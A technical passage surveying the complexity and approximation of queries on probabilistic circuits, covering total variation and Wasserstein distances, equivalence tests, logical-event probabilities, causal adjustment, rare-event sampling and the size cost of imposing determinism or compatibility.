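The method needs a way to draw states and compute their probabilities. In *Total Variation Distance Meets Probabilistic Inference*, Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues (2024) trace it to work from 2014 and call additive approximation "much easier" than relative approximation. For programs that only generate samples, Amit Sahai and Salil Vadhan showed that even an additive estimate is in general at least as hard as any problem in SZK, a class from cryptography that researchers believe contains hard problems. A smooth and decomposable circuit avoids this obstacle because one pass through it gives the probability of any state.

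### When the distance is tiny

Suppose a model has two independent faults. Under p, fault 1 has probability 1 in a billion and fault 2 has probability 2 in a billion, and under q the probabilities are swapped. The total variation distance is about 10⁻⁹. An estimate from samples will almost certainly be zero, because almost every sample contains no fault and the state without faults has the same probability under both models. Only a relative guarantee rules out an estimate of zero.

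Feng, Guo, Jerrum and Wang published a fast randomised method with a relative guarantee for independent variables in 2023, and a deterministic method followed in 2024. *Total Variation Distance Meets Probabilistic Inference* extends the guarantee to Bayesian networks by drawing samples mainly where the models can differ. For independent variables, with pᵢ and qᵢ as the distributions of variable i, the method uses

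$$g(x)=p(x)-\prod_i \min\big(p_i(x_i),\,q_i(x_i)\big).$$

A product of minimums never exceeds the minimum of the products, so g(x) is at least max(0, p(x) − q(x)). The method draws states with probability proportional to g, averages the ratio of max(0, p(x) − q(x)) to g(x), and multiplies the average by the sum of g. In the example with two faults, g sums to about 2 × 10⁻⁹. About half of the draws are "fault 2 only", with ratio 1, and the rest are "no fault", with ratio 0. The estimate is therefore about 10⁻⁹, which is correct.

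With n independent variables, the average ratio is at least 1/n, because the distance is at least as large as the distance for any single variable, and the total of g is at most the sum of the n single-variable distances. For 100 variables, 10,000 draws therefore keep the standard error to at most 10 per cent of the distance, however small the distance is.

On Bayesian networks, sampling from the modified distribution requires computing marginals. The guarantee therefore holds for two networks on the same graph if its treewidth grows at most logarithmically with the number of variables, and for any Bayesian network compared with the uniform distribution. It can't hold for all pairs of networks unless NP problems can be solved by fast randomised algorithms. In *On Approximating Total Variation Distance*, Bhattacharyya, Meel and colleagues (2023) prove that relative approximation is NP-hard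 for networks in which each variable depends directly on at most two others.

Approximation algorithms for mixtures of independent variables, such as the running example, came later. *On Computing Total Variation Distance Between Mixtures of Product Distributions* (2026) gives a fast randomized algorithm with small relative error for a constant number of components. *On Deterministically Computing Total Variation Distance via Zonotope Compression* (Fu, 2026) gives a deterministic one, but its running time contains the factor (n/ε)^(2K) for n variables, K components in total and relative error ε. With 100 variables, two mixtures of three components each and an error of 10 per cent, that factor is 10³⁶.

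*Total Variation Distance Estimation through Domain Reduction* (Bhattacharyya, Cormode and colleagues, September 2026) reduced the dependence on K to a polynomial. The algorithm goes through the variables one at a time and stores, for each partial state, a list of its probabilities under all K components. Later variables only multiply these entries by further factors, and p(x) − q(x) is a weighted sum of the final entries. The algorithm can therefore replace the exponentially many partial states with a small weighted selection, provided that the selection approximately preserves the total absolute value of every possible weighted sum. A known sampling technique finds such a selection, whose size depends on K and the required accuracy but not on the number of partial states.

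The same idea works on smooth and structured-decomposable circuits if both split their variables according to the same binary tree. The list then holds the outputs of all units that depend on a given group of variables, and the algorithm moves up the tree. Neither circuit has to be deterministic, whereas the exact algorithm for the KL divergence requires determinism. For circuits that split the variables in different ways, the theorem gives no relative guarantee, but sampling still gives an estimate with additive error.

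### Wasserstein distance

Total variation treats all changes of state alike. If p always predicts 20 degrees, a model that always predicts 21 is at distance 1 from it, and so is a model that always predicts 50. The Wasserstein distance also counts how far probability has to move. A coupling of p and q is a joint distribution over pairs of states (x, y) in which x follows p and y follows q, so it describes a plan for turning one distribution into the other. The Wasserstein distance of order r uses the cheapest plan:

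$$W_r^r(p,q)=\min_{\text{couplings}}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i |x_i-y_i|^r\Big].$$

For binary variables and r = 1, the distance between x and y is the number of variables whose values differ. The optimal plan for the running example moves a probability of 0.02 from (0,1) to (1,0), which changes two variables, so W₁ is 0.04. Total variation is the smallest probability, over all couplings, that x and y differ. On binary variables it is therefore at most W₁, and W₁ is at most n times the total variation.

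*Discrete Optimal Transport with Independent Marginals is #P-Hard* (Taşkesen, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues, 2022) proves that the Wasserstein distance between n independent fair coins and a distribution with only two possible states is #P-hard to compute, even to within an error that shrinks exponentially with n. The proof reduces from the problem of counting how many subsets of a list of whole numbers add up to at most a given limit.

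The connection is easiest to see for squared distances. We can place the two states, y₁ and y₂, so that a coin outcome is closer to y₁ exactly when its subset's sum is within the limit. The distance is smallest when every outcome can be sent to the closer state, which happens when the probability of y₁ equals the share of outcomes closer to it. For the numbers 1, 2 and 3 and a limit of 3, five of the eight subsets qualify, so the minimum is at a probability of 5/8. Computing the distance for a few values of this probability locates the minimum and gives the count.

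Both distributions have small circuits that are deterministic and compatible, so these properties do not make the order-2 distance tractable for numerical variables. *Optimal Transport for Probabilistic Circuits* describes the complexity for orders 1 and 2 as open, apparently without considering this result. The construction needs y₁ and y₂ to have coordinates other than 0 and 1, so it does not settle the question for circuits with only binary variables.

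As a substitute, *Optimal Transport for Probabilistic Circuits* proposes the circuit Wasserstein distance, which allows only plans that follow the structure of two compatible circuits. The algorithm works upwards on pairs of units:

- for two input units, it takes the exact distance between the two single-variable distributions;
- for two product units, it adds the distances of the matching factors;
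- for two sum units, it solves a small linear program that decides how much weight to move from each input of one unit to each input of the other.

The algorithm runs in time proportional to the product of the circuits' sizes if the number of inputs per sum unit is bounded. It considers only some of the possible transport plans, so its result is never below the true Wasserstein distance.

In the running example, the distance between components B and C is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. The reweighting moves 0.1 of weight from C to B, so the circuit distance is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, which is the exact value. It is also an upper bound on the total variation distance, tighter than the bound of 0.059 that follows from the exact KL divergence. Unlike a sampled estimate, this bound is guaranteed to hold.

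In experiments on random pairs of circuits over binary variables, run on a machine with 256 gigabytes of memory, exact computation ran out of memory or became numerically unstable in 15 of 45 settings. The circuit distance could be computed in all 45. In the 30 settings where both could be computed, the two distances ranked pairs of circuits similarly, with a mean Kendall correlation of 0.70 (agreement on about 85 per cent of comparisons) and a minimum of 0.52. For circuits over 784 variables, learned from images of handwritten digits, computing the circuit distance took less than five seconds per pair. The correlations support using the circuit distance to rank models by similarity, but they don't measure how much it exceeds the true distance.

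### Testing whether two circuits are exactly the same

Deciding whether two circuits define exactly the same distribution is much easier than measuring how different they are, but comparing their parameters does not settle the question. *Computational Explorations of Total Variation Distance* (Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues, 2024) points out that a fair coin has the same distribution as an even mixture of two coins that land heads with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. The circuit Wasserstein distance between these two descriptions is 1/6, although the distributions are identical.

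A randomised test avoids the problem by evaluating the circuits at points that are not states. In a circuit over binary variables, it replaces each input unit that gives the value 1 probability a with the expression a·t + (1 − a)(1 − t). This gives the original probabilities at t = 1 and t = 0, but t can be any number. The circuit becomes a polynomial in t₁, …, tₙ. Decomposability ensures that no variable is multiplied by itself, so the polynomial is fully determined by its values at the 2ⁿ states. The distributions are therefore equal exactly when the polynomials are identical.

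The test picks a random value for each tᵢ and evaluates both circuits once. If the results differ, the distributions certainly differ. If the distributions differ, the results can still match by chance, but the Schwartz–Zippel lemma limits this probability to n/N for n variables and N possible values for each tᵢ. With 1,000 variables and 2⁶⁴ possible values, the probability is below 10⁻¹⁶.

At t₁ = 2 and t₂ = 3, the running example and its deterministic version both give 3.26, while the reweighted version gives 3.24. The original and reweighted polynomials differ by 0.02·(t₁ − t₂), so the test misses the change only when t₁ = t₂.

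Once the test finds a difference, it can produce a state to which the models assign different probabilities. It sets the variables to 0 or 1 one at a time, choosing values for which the remaining polynomials still differ. An auditor could use the test to check that a restructured or compressed circuit still defines the approved distribution, however different the two graphs look. The arithmetic has to be exact, for example with whole numbers modulo a large prime, because a rounding error in one weight makes two circuits unequal. The test therefore can't distinguish harmless rounding from a dangerous change.

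The test also casts doubt on a published hardness result. *Optimal Transport for Probabilistic Circuits* states that the Wasserstein distance of infinite order is coNP-hard to compute on circuits over binary variables, even if they are deterministic and structured-decomposable. For binary variables, this distance is 0 if the distributions are equal and 1 otherwise, so the randomised test computes it in polynomial time. If the theorem were true, every problem in NP would have a fast randomised solution. To reduce from the equivalence of two logical formulas, the proof in the appendix builds a mixture from each formula, but equivalent formulas can give different mixtures. For example, "X1" gives the state (1,1) probability 0.5, while "X1, or X1 and X2" gives it 0.75.

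*Computational Explorations of Total Variation Distance* gives a deterministic test for whether two mixtures of independent variables, each with k components, are equal. The algorithm adds one variable at a time. Each assignment to the variables added so far has a list of 2k weighted probabilities, one per component, and the mixtures agree on that assignment if the two halves of the list have the same total. Adding a variable multiplies each entry by a factor that depends only on the component and the new value. If one list is a linear combination of others, it therefore stays the same combination of them when all are extended by the same values, so the algorithm can skip it. The algorithm keeps at most 2k linearly independent lists, extends each by every value of the next variable, and stops if it finds a disagreement. Its running time grows linearly with the number of variables and with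 the fourth power of k.

No such test exists for Bayesian networks unless P = NP. In their 2023 proof, Bhattacharyya and colleagues take the network of fair coins that encodes a logical formula and build two versions of it, each with one more variable, Z. In the first, Z is a fair coin, while in the second, Z is always 1 when the formula is true and a fair coin otherwise. If k of the 2ⁿ assignments satisfy the formula, the total variation distance is k/2ⁿ⁺¹. For "X1 or X2", three of the four assignments satisfy the formula, so the distance is 3/8. The networks differ exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so deciding whether they differ is NP-complete. Compiling both networks into smooth and decomposable circuits would make the randomised test available, but for some formulas these circuits may be exponentially large.

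## Probabilities of logical events and averages over another model

Total variation distance limits how much the probability of any event can differ between two models, but it doesn't give the probability of a particular event. Suppose a circuit models a plant with 20 pumps, each with its own valve, and a pump breaks if it runs while its valve is closed. An examiner wants the probability that this happens to at least one pump. A logical formula φ describes such an event. If φ(x) is 1 in the states where the formula is true and 0 elsewhere, its probability under a circuit p is

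$$P(\varphi)=\sum_x p(x)\,\varphi(x).$$

In the running example, the formula "X1 equals X2" is true in (0,0) and (1,1), so its probability is 0.40 + 0.48 = 0.88.

Some formulas need only a few marginals. "Pump 1 runs and valve 1 is closed" fixes two variables, so one upward pass gives its probability. The probability of "at least one pump runs" is one minus the probability of "no pump runs", which is also a marginal. The examiner's event joins 20 conditions with "or". Inclusion–exclusion adds the probabilities of the single conditions, subtracts those of pairs, adds those of triples and so on, which takes 2²⁰ − 1 marginals, or about a million. With 100 conditions it would take 2¹⁰⁰ − 1, which is infeasible.

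No exact method can quickly compute the probability of every formula unless the counting problems in #P have fast solutions. The problem is #P-hard even for a uniform distribution over n binary variables, which is a circuit with one product unit over n fair coins. Under this distribution, the probability of a formula is its number of solutions divided by 2ⁿ. The circuit has no sum units and is compatible with every smooth and decomposable circuit, so the difficulty comes from the formula, and no additional property of the distribution's circuit can remove it.

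*Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) breaks the rules of 9×9 Sudoku into 810 conditions, each stating that two cells in the same row, column or box differ. If every cell held an independent, uniformly random digit from 1 to 9, the board would be valid with probability 6.67 × 10²¹/9⁸¹, or about 3.4 × 10⁻⁵⁶. We know this probability only because mathematicians have counted the valid boards, and that count is not enough when the digit probabilities differ from cell to cell.

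### Multiplying the formula into the circuit

The standard remedy is to write the formula φ as a circuit too. A sum unit with weights of 1 replaces each "or", a product unit replaces each "and", and an input unit outputs 1 or 0 for a statement about one variable. The sum units must be deterministic, because otherwise a state that satisfied two inputs of the same unit would count twice. Multiplying this circuit by p and summing over all states gives P(φ).

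The event "X1 equals X2" becomes a sum of two products, "both are 0" and "both are 1". Pairing these with the components A, B and C gives six products, three of which are zero at every state. Of the other three, A with "both are 0" contributes 0.4, and B and C with "both are 1" contribute 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 each. The total is 0.88.

The general algorithm, which Vergari and colleagues prove correct for any two compatible circuits, starts with the two roots and works downwards. It has a rule for each kind of pair:

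- For two input units over the same variable, it multiplies their functions value by value.
- For two product units, it multiplies the factors that have the same scope and joins the results with a new product unit.
- For two sum units, it multiplies every input of one by every input of the other and gives each result the product of the two weights.
- For two units without a common variable, it joins them with a product unit.

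The algorithm stores each result, so it never multiplies the same two units twice. Multiplying a sum unit with *a* inputs by one with *b* inputs produces a sum unit with at most *a·b* inputs. The new circuit's size and the time to build it are therefore at most proportional to the product of the two original circuits' sizes. Multiplying a distribution with 100,000 connections by a formula with 1,000 can produce a circuit with up to about 100 million connections. The result is often smaller because the algorithm drops pairs whose product is always zero, like the three above.

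Only the rule for product units requires the circuits to be compatible, and no rule requires p to be deterministic. A 2015 algorithm covered only probabilistic sentential decision diagrams, which are deterministic. Vergari and colleagues also allow formulas over continuous variables, such as "the temperature is above 30 or the pressure is below 2".

Dividing the product circuit's output by 0.88 gives a smooth and decomposable circuit for the running example's distribution given that X1 equals X2. One pass through this circuit computes the probability that X1=1 under the same condition, which is 0.48/0.88, or about 0.55.

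Some formulas can be multiplied into any smooth and decomposable circuit. If a formula joins k conditions with "or", and no two of them can hold at once, its circuit is a flat sum of k products, which is omni-compatible. The formula's probability is then the sum of k marginals.

### When the splits do not match

Two small circuits can have a product that is hard to compute, as with the incompatible pair from the hardness proof for entropy, β ("all copies of each variable agree") and γ ("every clause holds on its own copies"). If p is uniform over the states that β allows, the probability of the event γ is the share of assignments that satisfy the original formula. For the two-clause formula from the first section, β allows four states and γ holds in two of them, so the probability is 0.5.

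Vergari and colleagues conclude that representing the product of two incompatible circuits as a decomposable circuit is #P-hard, even if both are deterministic and structured-decomposable, because one pass through that decomposable circuit would count the solutions of a formula encoded in the two. A rule that is easy to check on one model can therefore be hard to check on another of the same size.

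Multiplying many circuits can be hard even when they are compatible. Combining m rules requires a chain of m multiplications, and the product of m circuits of size s can grow to about size sᵐ. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* reports that no existing exact compiler is known to produce a manageable circuit for the 9×9 Sudoku rules in reasonable time, although each of the 810 conditions is trivial on its own.

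### Exactly k variables are on

Some events with an enormous number of states are easy on every smooth and decomposable circuit. "Exactly 50 of 100 binary variables are 1" is true in about 10²⁹ states. Broadrick, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Limits of Tractable Marginalization*, compute the probability of such events by introducing a symbol t that marks each variable with value 1. An input unit that gives the value 1 probability a then outputs (1 − a) + a·t instead of a number. In the running example, A outputs 1, and B and C each output t·(0.2 + 0.8t). The root computes

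$$0.4+0.6\,(0.2t+0.8t^2)=0.40+0.12\,t+0.48\,t^2.$$

The coefficient of tᵏ is the probability that exactly k variables are 1. With n variables, one can also recover the coefficients from n + 1 ordinary passes, each with a different number in place of t. This works because t raised to the number of ones is a product with one factor per variable, so it factors along any split of the variables.

Broadrick and colleagues prove that some models with fast marginals lack this ability, assuming that #P-complete problems have no polynomial-time solutions. Their example is the uniform distribution over the solutions of a system of parity equations, each of which states that the sum of some binary variables is odd or even. Fixing some of the variables leaves another such system. Gaussian elimination finds its number r of independent equations, and with v remaining variables it has either 2^(v−r) solutions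 or none, so marginals are easy to compute. But counting the solutions with exactly k ones is #P-complete, even if every equation has only three variables.

To encode every such system in a single function, Broadrick and colleagues add two variables, y and z, for each triple of the n original variables. The function requires the triple's sum plus y to be odd, and z to be the opposite of y. Fixing y=0 and z=1 imposes the equation, because the triple's sum must then be odd. If y is left free, it takes whatever value makes the sum odd, so the triple is unconstrained. Exactly one of y and z is 1, so the n³ pairs add n³ ones to every state. The number of states with k + n³ ones is therefore the number of solutions with k ones, which is #P-hard to compute.

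This distribution has fast marginals but, under the same assumption, no circuit for it can be constructed in polynomial time. The result covers sum-product networks and all other common models with fast marginals, since each can be written as a circuit that computes a polynomial in which no variable is squared. The circuit can evaluate this polynomial at any numbers. Setting a variable to 0 or 1 fixes it, and setting it to 1/2 and doubling the result sums it out. A method that only computes marginals therefore gives the polynomial's values only at points whose coordinates are 0, 1/2 or 1, but the probability of exactly k ones depends on its values at other points.

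### The average output of a classifier

Any function f, such as the score a classifier assigns to each state, can replace the formula φ. The sum Σ p(x)f(x) is then the average score under p. This average is useful when some features are missing. Suppose a decision tree assigns a score of 0.1 to states with X1=0, 0.5 to (1,0) and 0.9 to (1,1). If only X1=1 is known, the average score over X2 is (0.06 × 0.5 + 0.48 × 0.9)/0.54 = 0.856. Filling in the most probable value of X2 instead gives 0.9.

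Each leaf of a decision tree fixes some variables, and no two leaves apply to the same state. A tree's average score under any smooth and decomposable circuit is therefore the sum of its leaves' scores, each weighted by the marginal probability of that leaf. The average of a weighted sum of trees is the weighted sum of their averages, so a forest of 100 trees with 64 leaves each takes 6,400 marginals. The variance of the score also requires the probability that both leaves apply for every pair of leaves from different trees, which takes about 20 million marginals.

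The share of cases in which the score exceeds a threshold is much harder to compute than the average score. A list of whole numbers can be turned into a forest in which each tree looks at one variable and outputs the corresponding number if the variable is 1 and 0 otherwise. If the variables are independent fair coin flips, the average score is half the sum of the numbers, or 3 for the numbers 1, 2 and 3. The probability that the score stays within a limit is the share of subsets whose sum is within it, so computing it solves the #P-hard counting problem from the proof about the Wasserstein distance. For logistic regression, even the average is hard to compute. With large enough weights, its output is almost exactly 1 within the limit and almost exactly 0 above it, so its average under fair coin flips also gives the count.

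If f is itself a circuit, such as a regression circuit learned from data, and is compatible with p, the product algorithm computes the average of f in time proportional to the product of the two circuits' sizes. Without compatibility, computing the average is #P-hard, because β can be the distribution and γ the function.

### Expected kernels

A kernel k(x, x′) scores how similar two states are. Its expected value M(p,q), for x drawn from p and x′ drawn from q, leads to a measure of distance called the maximum mean discrepancy:

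$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(p,q)=M(p,p)+M(q,q)-2M(p,q).$$

If the kernel is 1 for identical states and 0 otherwise, M(p,q) is Σ p(x)q(x) and the formula gives the squared loss. *Tractable Computation of Expected Kernels* (Li, Zeng et al., 2021) uses this case to show that computing expected kernels is #P-hard even for deterministic and structured-decomposable circuits, because the two circuits may split the variables differently.

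They also show that the computation takes time proportional to the product of the sizes of the three circuits if the two distributions are compatible and the kernel has a circuit that splits its variables in the same way. Many common kernels meet the kernel condition automatically because they multiply one factor per variable. Examples are the Gaussian kernel and kernels whose value shrinks by a fixed factor for each variable on which the two inputs differ.

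These kernels can help where the squared loss is misleadingly small. For the two models that share 99 fair coins but always disagree on one further variable, the squared loss is about 3 × 10⁻³⁰. A kernel that multiplies by 0.99 for each differing variable gives a squared discrepancy of 0.012. The result depends on the factor the examiner chooses, and a factor of 1/2 gives only 4 × 10⁻¹³.

### Effects of interventions

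A circuit learned from records describes what people observed, not what would happen if someone intervened. Suppose half of all patients are severely ill (Z=1), doctors treat 80 per cent of the severe cases and 20 per cent of the mild ones, and recovery depends on both:

| | Severe | Mild | All observed patients | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery if treated | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
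| Recovery if untreated | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The observed rates make the treatment look harmful because severe cases receive it more often. Backdoor adjustment corrects this by averaging over the severity of all patients, treated or not:

$$P(y\mid do(x))=\sum_z P(z)\,P(y\mid x,z).$$

The formula is valid only if Z accounts for every common cause of treatment and recovery. The circuit can't confirm this, so the examiner needs a causal graph from another source. If there is an unrecorded common cause but the treatment acts only through a recorded intermediate variable Z, one can under suitable conditions use frontdoor adjustment instead:

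$$P(y\mid do(x))=\sum_z P(z\mid x)\sum_{x'}P(x')\,P(y\mid x',z).$$

With many variables in Z, the sums have too many terms to compute one by one. Wang and Kwiatkowska gave the first polynomial-time algorithms for such queries on circuits, writing them as chains of marginals, products and reciprocals. The reciprocal of P(x,z) is the demanding step. It needs marginal determinism for X and Z together, because it comes after summing out the outcome Y. Wang and colleagues give these sufficient conditions, in addition to smoothness and decomposability, for a circuit of size S:

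| Query | Structure | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | structured-decomposable; marginally deterministic for X and Z together | S² |
| Backdoor | marginally deterministic for Z, and for X and Z together | S |
| Frontdoor | structured-decomposable; marginally deterministic for X, and for X and Z together | S² |

In each row, the required sets of variables are nested, so the conditions do not force any state to have probability zero.

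Backdoor adjustment is #P-hard without structured decomposability, even if the circuit is deterministic and marginally deterministic for X and Z together. In the reduction, X is a fair coin and Z contains the copies of a formula's variables. If X=0, Y is 0 and Z is uniform over the states that β allows. If X=1, Z consists of fair coins and Y is 1 exactly when γ holds. The adjusted probability of Y=1 under X=1 is then the average of γ over both cases, weighted equally. The average for X=1 is easy to compute, and the average for X=0 is the share of assignments that satisfy the formula. For the two-clause formula, the result is 0.5 × 9/16 + 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.531.

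Sampling can approximate the backdoor formula without any of this structure. The formula averages P(y|x,z) over values of Z drawn from the circuit, and two upward passes compute P(y|x,z) exactly for each draw. These values lie between 0 and 1, so about 18,400 draws are again enough for an additive error of 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence.

### Rare events

Sampling is equally simple for logical events, since checking a formula on one state is fast, but it becomes impractical when the event is rare. Estimating a probability P with a standard error of 10 per cent of P takes about 100/P draws, which is 100 million draws for a one-in-a-million event.

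When an event joins simple conditions with "or", a method that Richard Karp and Michael Luby published in 1983 avoids this problem. It samples only from states in which the event occurs. For conditions C₁ to Cₘ on a smooth and decomposable circuit, it works as follows:

1. Compute the probability of each condition with one upward pass, and let S be their total.
2. Pick a condition with probability P(Cᵢ)/S.
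3. Draw a state from the circuit's conditional distribution given that condition.
4. Count how many of the m conditions hold in the state, and record one divided by this count.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and multiply the average record by S.

S is too large because it counts a state once for every condition that holds in it, and the recorded values correct for this. In the running example, the event "X1=1 or X2=1" has S = 0.54 + 0.54 = 1.08. The method draws (1,1), where both conditions hold, with probability 0.96/1.08 and records 1/2. Otherwise it records 1. The average recorded value is 0.556, and 1.08 × 0.556 = 0.60, the correct probability.

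Each record is between 1/m and 1, so the average is at least 1/m, however rare the event is. With 25·m draws, the standard error is therefore at most 10 per cent of the true probability. For the 20 pumps, that is 500 draws, even if the chance of any failure is one in a million. The circuit needs neither determinism nor compatibility, because the method only computes the probability of each condition and samples from the circuit given that condition.

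The method can't extend to all formulas, since approximating the probability of an arbitrary formula within any factor decides whether it is satisfiable. It is useful when violations of a rule are rare, but not when satisfying the rule is rare. "No pump runs against a closed valve" fails when at least one of 20 conditions holds, so the method can estimate the probability of a violation accurately. The Sudoku rules fail when at least one of 7,290 conditions holds, each stating that two particular cells contain the same particular digit. With random digits, the probability of a violation is almost exactly 1, and an estimate within 1 per cent of it is too coarse to give a useful estimate of the probability of satisfying the rules, which is 3.4 × 10⁻⁵⁶.

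### Certified bounds and compressed products

Recent work on approximation comes mostly from neurosymbolic systems, in which a neural network predicts probabilities for a set of facts and a logical rule or a program combines them. *DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability of a given output without compiling the program. It fixes the facts one at a time, and after each step a checker determines whether every completion of the partial assignment gives the output, none does, or the result is still undetermined. The total probability of the assignments confirmed so far is a lower bound, and one minus the total probability of those excluded is an upper bound.

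Valentin and colleagues assume that the network's predictions are independent, so the probability of a partial assignment is a product. On a circuit, one upward pass computes this probability. For "X1=1 or X2=1" in the running example, the assignments with X1=1 satisfy the event and have total probability 0.54. Those with both variables at 0 violate it and have total probability 0.40. The true probability therefore lies between 0.54 and 0.60. The midpoint, 0.57, has an additive error of at most 0.03, and the geometric mean, 0.569, is within a factor of 1.054 of the true value. The user can stop the search when either error is small enough or when time runs out.

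These bounds are certain, unlike a sampled estimate, but the search may have to check exponentially many assignments. For a relative guarantee, the search must also confirm at least one case in which the event occurs, which for a general formula is as hard as satisfiability. In tests on adding two numbers given as uncertain digits, the exact version of the search solved problems with seven or more digits, on which the established system ProbLog ran out of time.

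*Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* compares three points at which a method can save computation: when it compiles each rule, when it multiplies the compiled rules, and when it combines whatever it has not multiplied. The most common shortcut at the last point is to treat the rules as independent and multiply their probabilities. For a Sudoku board of random digits, each of the 810 conditions holds with probability 8/9, so the shortcut gives (8/9)⁸¹⁰ ≈ 3.7 × 10⁻⁴², about 10¹⁴ times the true probability that they all hold.

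The paper's alternative methods compress the products instead. They store each rule as a tensor train, a chain with one small matrix for each value of each variable. Multiplying the matrices that match a state's values gives the rule's value at that state. Tensor trains are a special kind of structured-decomposable circuit. Multiplying two of them multiplies the widths of their matrices, so the methods shrink the matrices after each step by discarding the least important components. In the versions based on singular value decomposition, the user can limit the resulting error. If the squared errors over all states sum to at most ε², the error in the event's probability is at most ε times the square root of Σ p(x)².

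In tests on six tasks, including Sudoku and arithmetic, the compressed products gave estimates that were orders of magnitude more accurate than earlier approximations. Networks trained with them also learned better on tasks whose rules interact closely. The independence shortcut still works for training in many applications, since a network can learn from a score that is far from the true probability, but it is unreliable for estimating the probability itself.

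## The price of adding the missing structure

The usual response to a hardness result is to build a circuit with the right structure, such as a deterministic one for finding the mode or a compatible one for checking a rule. This assumes that such a circuit exists at a reasonable size, that someone can find it, that it still describes the data well, and that one structure serves every question. *Optimal Transport for Probabilistic Circuits* notes that structural properties do not limit which distributions a circuit can represent, only how small the circuit can be. That holds for determinism and structured decomposability, but imposing them can make the circuit exponentially larger.

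### Splitting the variables differently

Suppose the plant from the previous section has 100 pumps, each with its own valve, and the rule is that no pump runs against a closed valve. A circuit that pairs each pump with its valve represents the rule as a product of 100 small factors and has about 700 connections. But if the model's top product separates all pumps from all valves, a compatible circuit for the rule must be a sum of terms of the form f(pumps)·g(valves). Each of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of running pumps allows a different set of valve positions, and none of the resulting functions over the valves is a weighted sum of the others. The compatible circuit therefore needs at least 2¹⁰⁰ product units.

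*The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) uses the smallest number of such terms to measure what a structured-decomposable circuit can express. If a division of the variables matches one of the circuit's splits, the circuit's width at that split limits the number of terms. If it cuts across the splits, the limits for the separate parts multiply. In the circuit for the rule, each pump–valve pair contributes a factor of 2, which allows 2¹⁰⁰ terms, and the rule needs all of them.

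Restructuring the model instead of the rule may take far less computation. *Restructuring Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm that rewrites any smooth and structured-decomposable circuit to follow a chosen tree of splits.

1. It turns the circuit into a tree-shaped Bayesian network. Each group of variables that the circuit splits gets a hidden variable, which records the product unit used for that group.
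2. For each group in the new tree, it selects hidden variables that separate the group from all other variables. Once their values are fixed, the group is independent of the rest.
3. Working upwards, it builds one sum unit for each group and each joint value of the selected hidden variables.

The new circuit's size is at most proportional to n·h^M, where n is the number of variables in the original circuit, h is the maximum number of product units per group, and M is the maximum number of hidden variables involved in any step. Suppose the model describes the pumps by one chain, from pump 1 to pump 100, and the valves by another. Regrouping the pumps and valves into pairs involves four hidden variables at a time, so with h = 10 the new circuit has on the order of a million connections. Restructuring the rule to match the model would involve 100 hidden variables at once, so an examiner with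 two incompatible circuits should consider restructuring either one.

The algorithm preserves determinism, because each state of a deterministic circuit fixes the values of all the hidden variables. Zhang and colleagues do not know whether it always finds the smallest result.

They also identify cases where the cost stays moderate. A circuit is contiguous if the variables have a fixed order and every unit covers an unbroken run of them. Hidden Markov models, which describe sequences one step at a time, have this form. Multiplying such a chain of size S by any contiguous circuit of size T gives a circuit whose size is at most proportional to S²·T, even if the second circuit is not structured-decomposable. If the first circuit is contiguous but splits its variables in a tree of depth d, the bound becomes S^(12d)·T. For a balanced tree over 128 variables, d is 7 and the exponent is 84, so the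 bound is too large to be useful in practice.

Restructuring a circuit is easier when any shallow tree is acceptable. Zhang and colleagues show that every structured-decomposable circuit has an equivalent of size proportional to n·h³ whose depth grows only logarithmically with n. The large increases in size arise when the tree must match that of another circuit.

### Removing overlap

Choi and Darwiche use a function named after Martin Sauerhoff to prove that requiring determinism can make circuits exponentially larger. The function's input is an n-by-n grid of zeros and ones. It equals 1 if an odd number of rows, or an odd number of columns, have a count of ones divisible by three.

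A circuit can check the row rule by going through the grid row by row, tracking only the current row's count modulo 3 and whether the number of qualifying rows so far is odd. Its size is therefore proportional to n². A second circuit does the same for columns. Both are deterministic, and their sum has only one overlapping sum unit, at the root, but every deterministic circuit for this sum has size exponential in n.

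Allowing a small error does not remove the problem, according to Leland and Choi (2025) in *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Probabilistic Circuits* (also listed as *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Tractable Probabilistic Models*). Any deterministic and decomposable circuit whose total variation distance from the sum's distribution is slightly less than 1/16 still has size exponential in n. The result does not depend on P ≠ NP.

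This is because the states to which a deterministic circuit gives positive probability can be split, using a technique by Simone Bova and colleagues, into non-overlapping "rectangles", at most as many as the circuit has units. In each rectangle, the variables fall into two parts, each with at least a third of them, and any allowed setting of one part can be combined with any allowed setting of the other. Sauerhoff had shown that even a rough match to his function requires exponentially many such rectangles.

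Two steps of Leland and Choi's published proof fail as written. One step treats the sum as almost uniform over the states where the function is 1. But for large n, both rules hold in about a third of those states, and the sum counts these states twice, so its distance from uniform is about 1/6. The other step removes improbable states by deleting connections, which is not always possible. With two independent coins that each land on 1 with probability 0.7, the state (0,0) has probability 0.09, below the proof's cut-off of 1/8, but every connection it uses is also used by a state with probability 0.21.

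Both steps can be repaired. One can compare the deterministic circuit directly with the sum, and remove improbable states by subdividing each rectangle according to the size of its two factors. The subdivision multiplies the number of rectangles by only a polynomial amount, so the exponential bound still holds.

Harviainen, Peruvemba Ramaswamy and Koivisto (2023) note in *On Inference and Learning With Probabilistic Generating Circuits* that circuits with negative weights can be exponentially smaller than circuits without them. But deciding whether a circuit with negative weights defines a probability distribution is NP-hard, as mentioned earlier.

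### Finding a circuit that exists

Even when a small deterministic circuit exists, finding it can be hard. The circuits β and γ from the entropy proof show this. Both are deterministic, and their sum is 2 exactly at the satisfying assignments of the formula they encode.

Suppose a fast method took any sum of two deterministic circuits and either returned an equivalent deterministic circuit or reported that no small one exists. If the formula is unsatisfiable, β and γ never overlap, so β + γ is already a small deterministic circuit. A report that none exists would therefore mean that the formula is satisfiable. If the method returned a circuit, one max-product pass would find its maximum, which is 2 if the formula is satisfiable and less than 2 otherwise. The method would therefore decide satisfiability, so representing a sum of two deterministic circuits as a single deterministic circuit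 is NP-hard.

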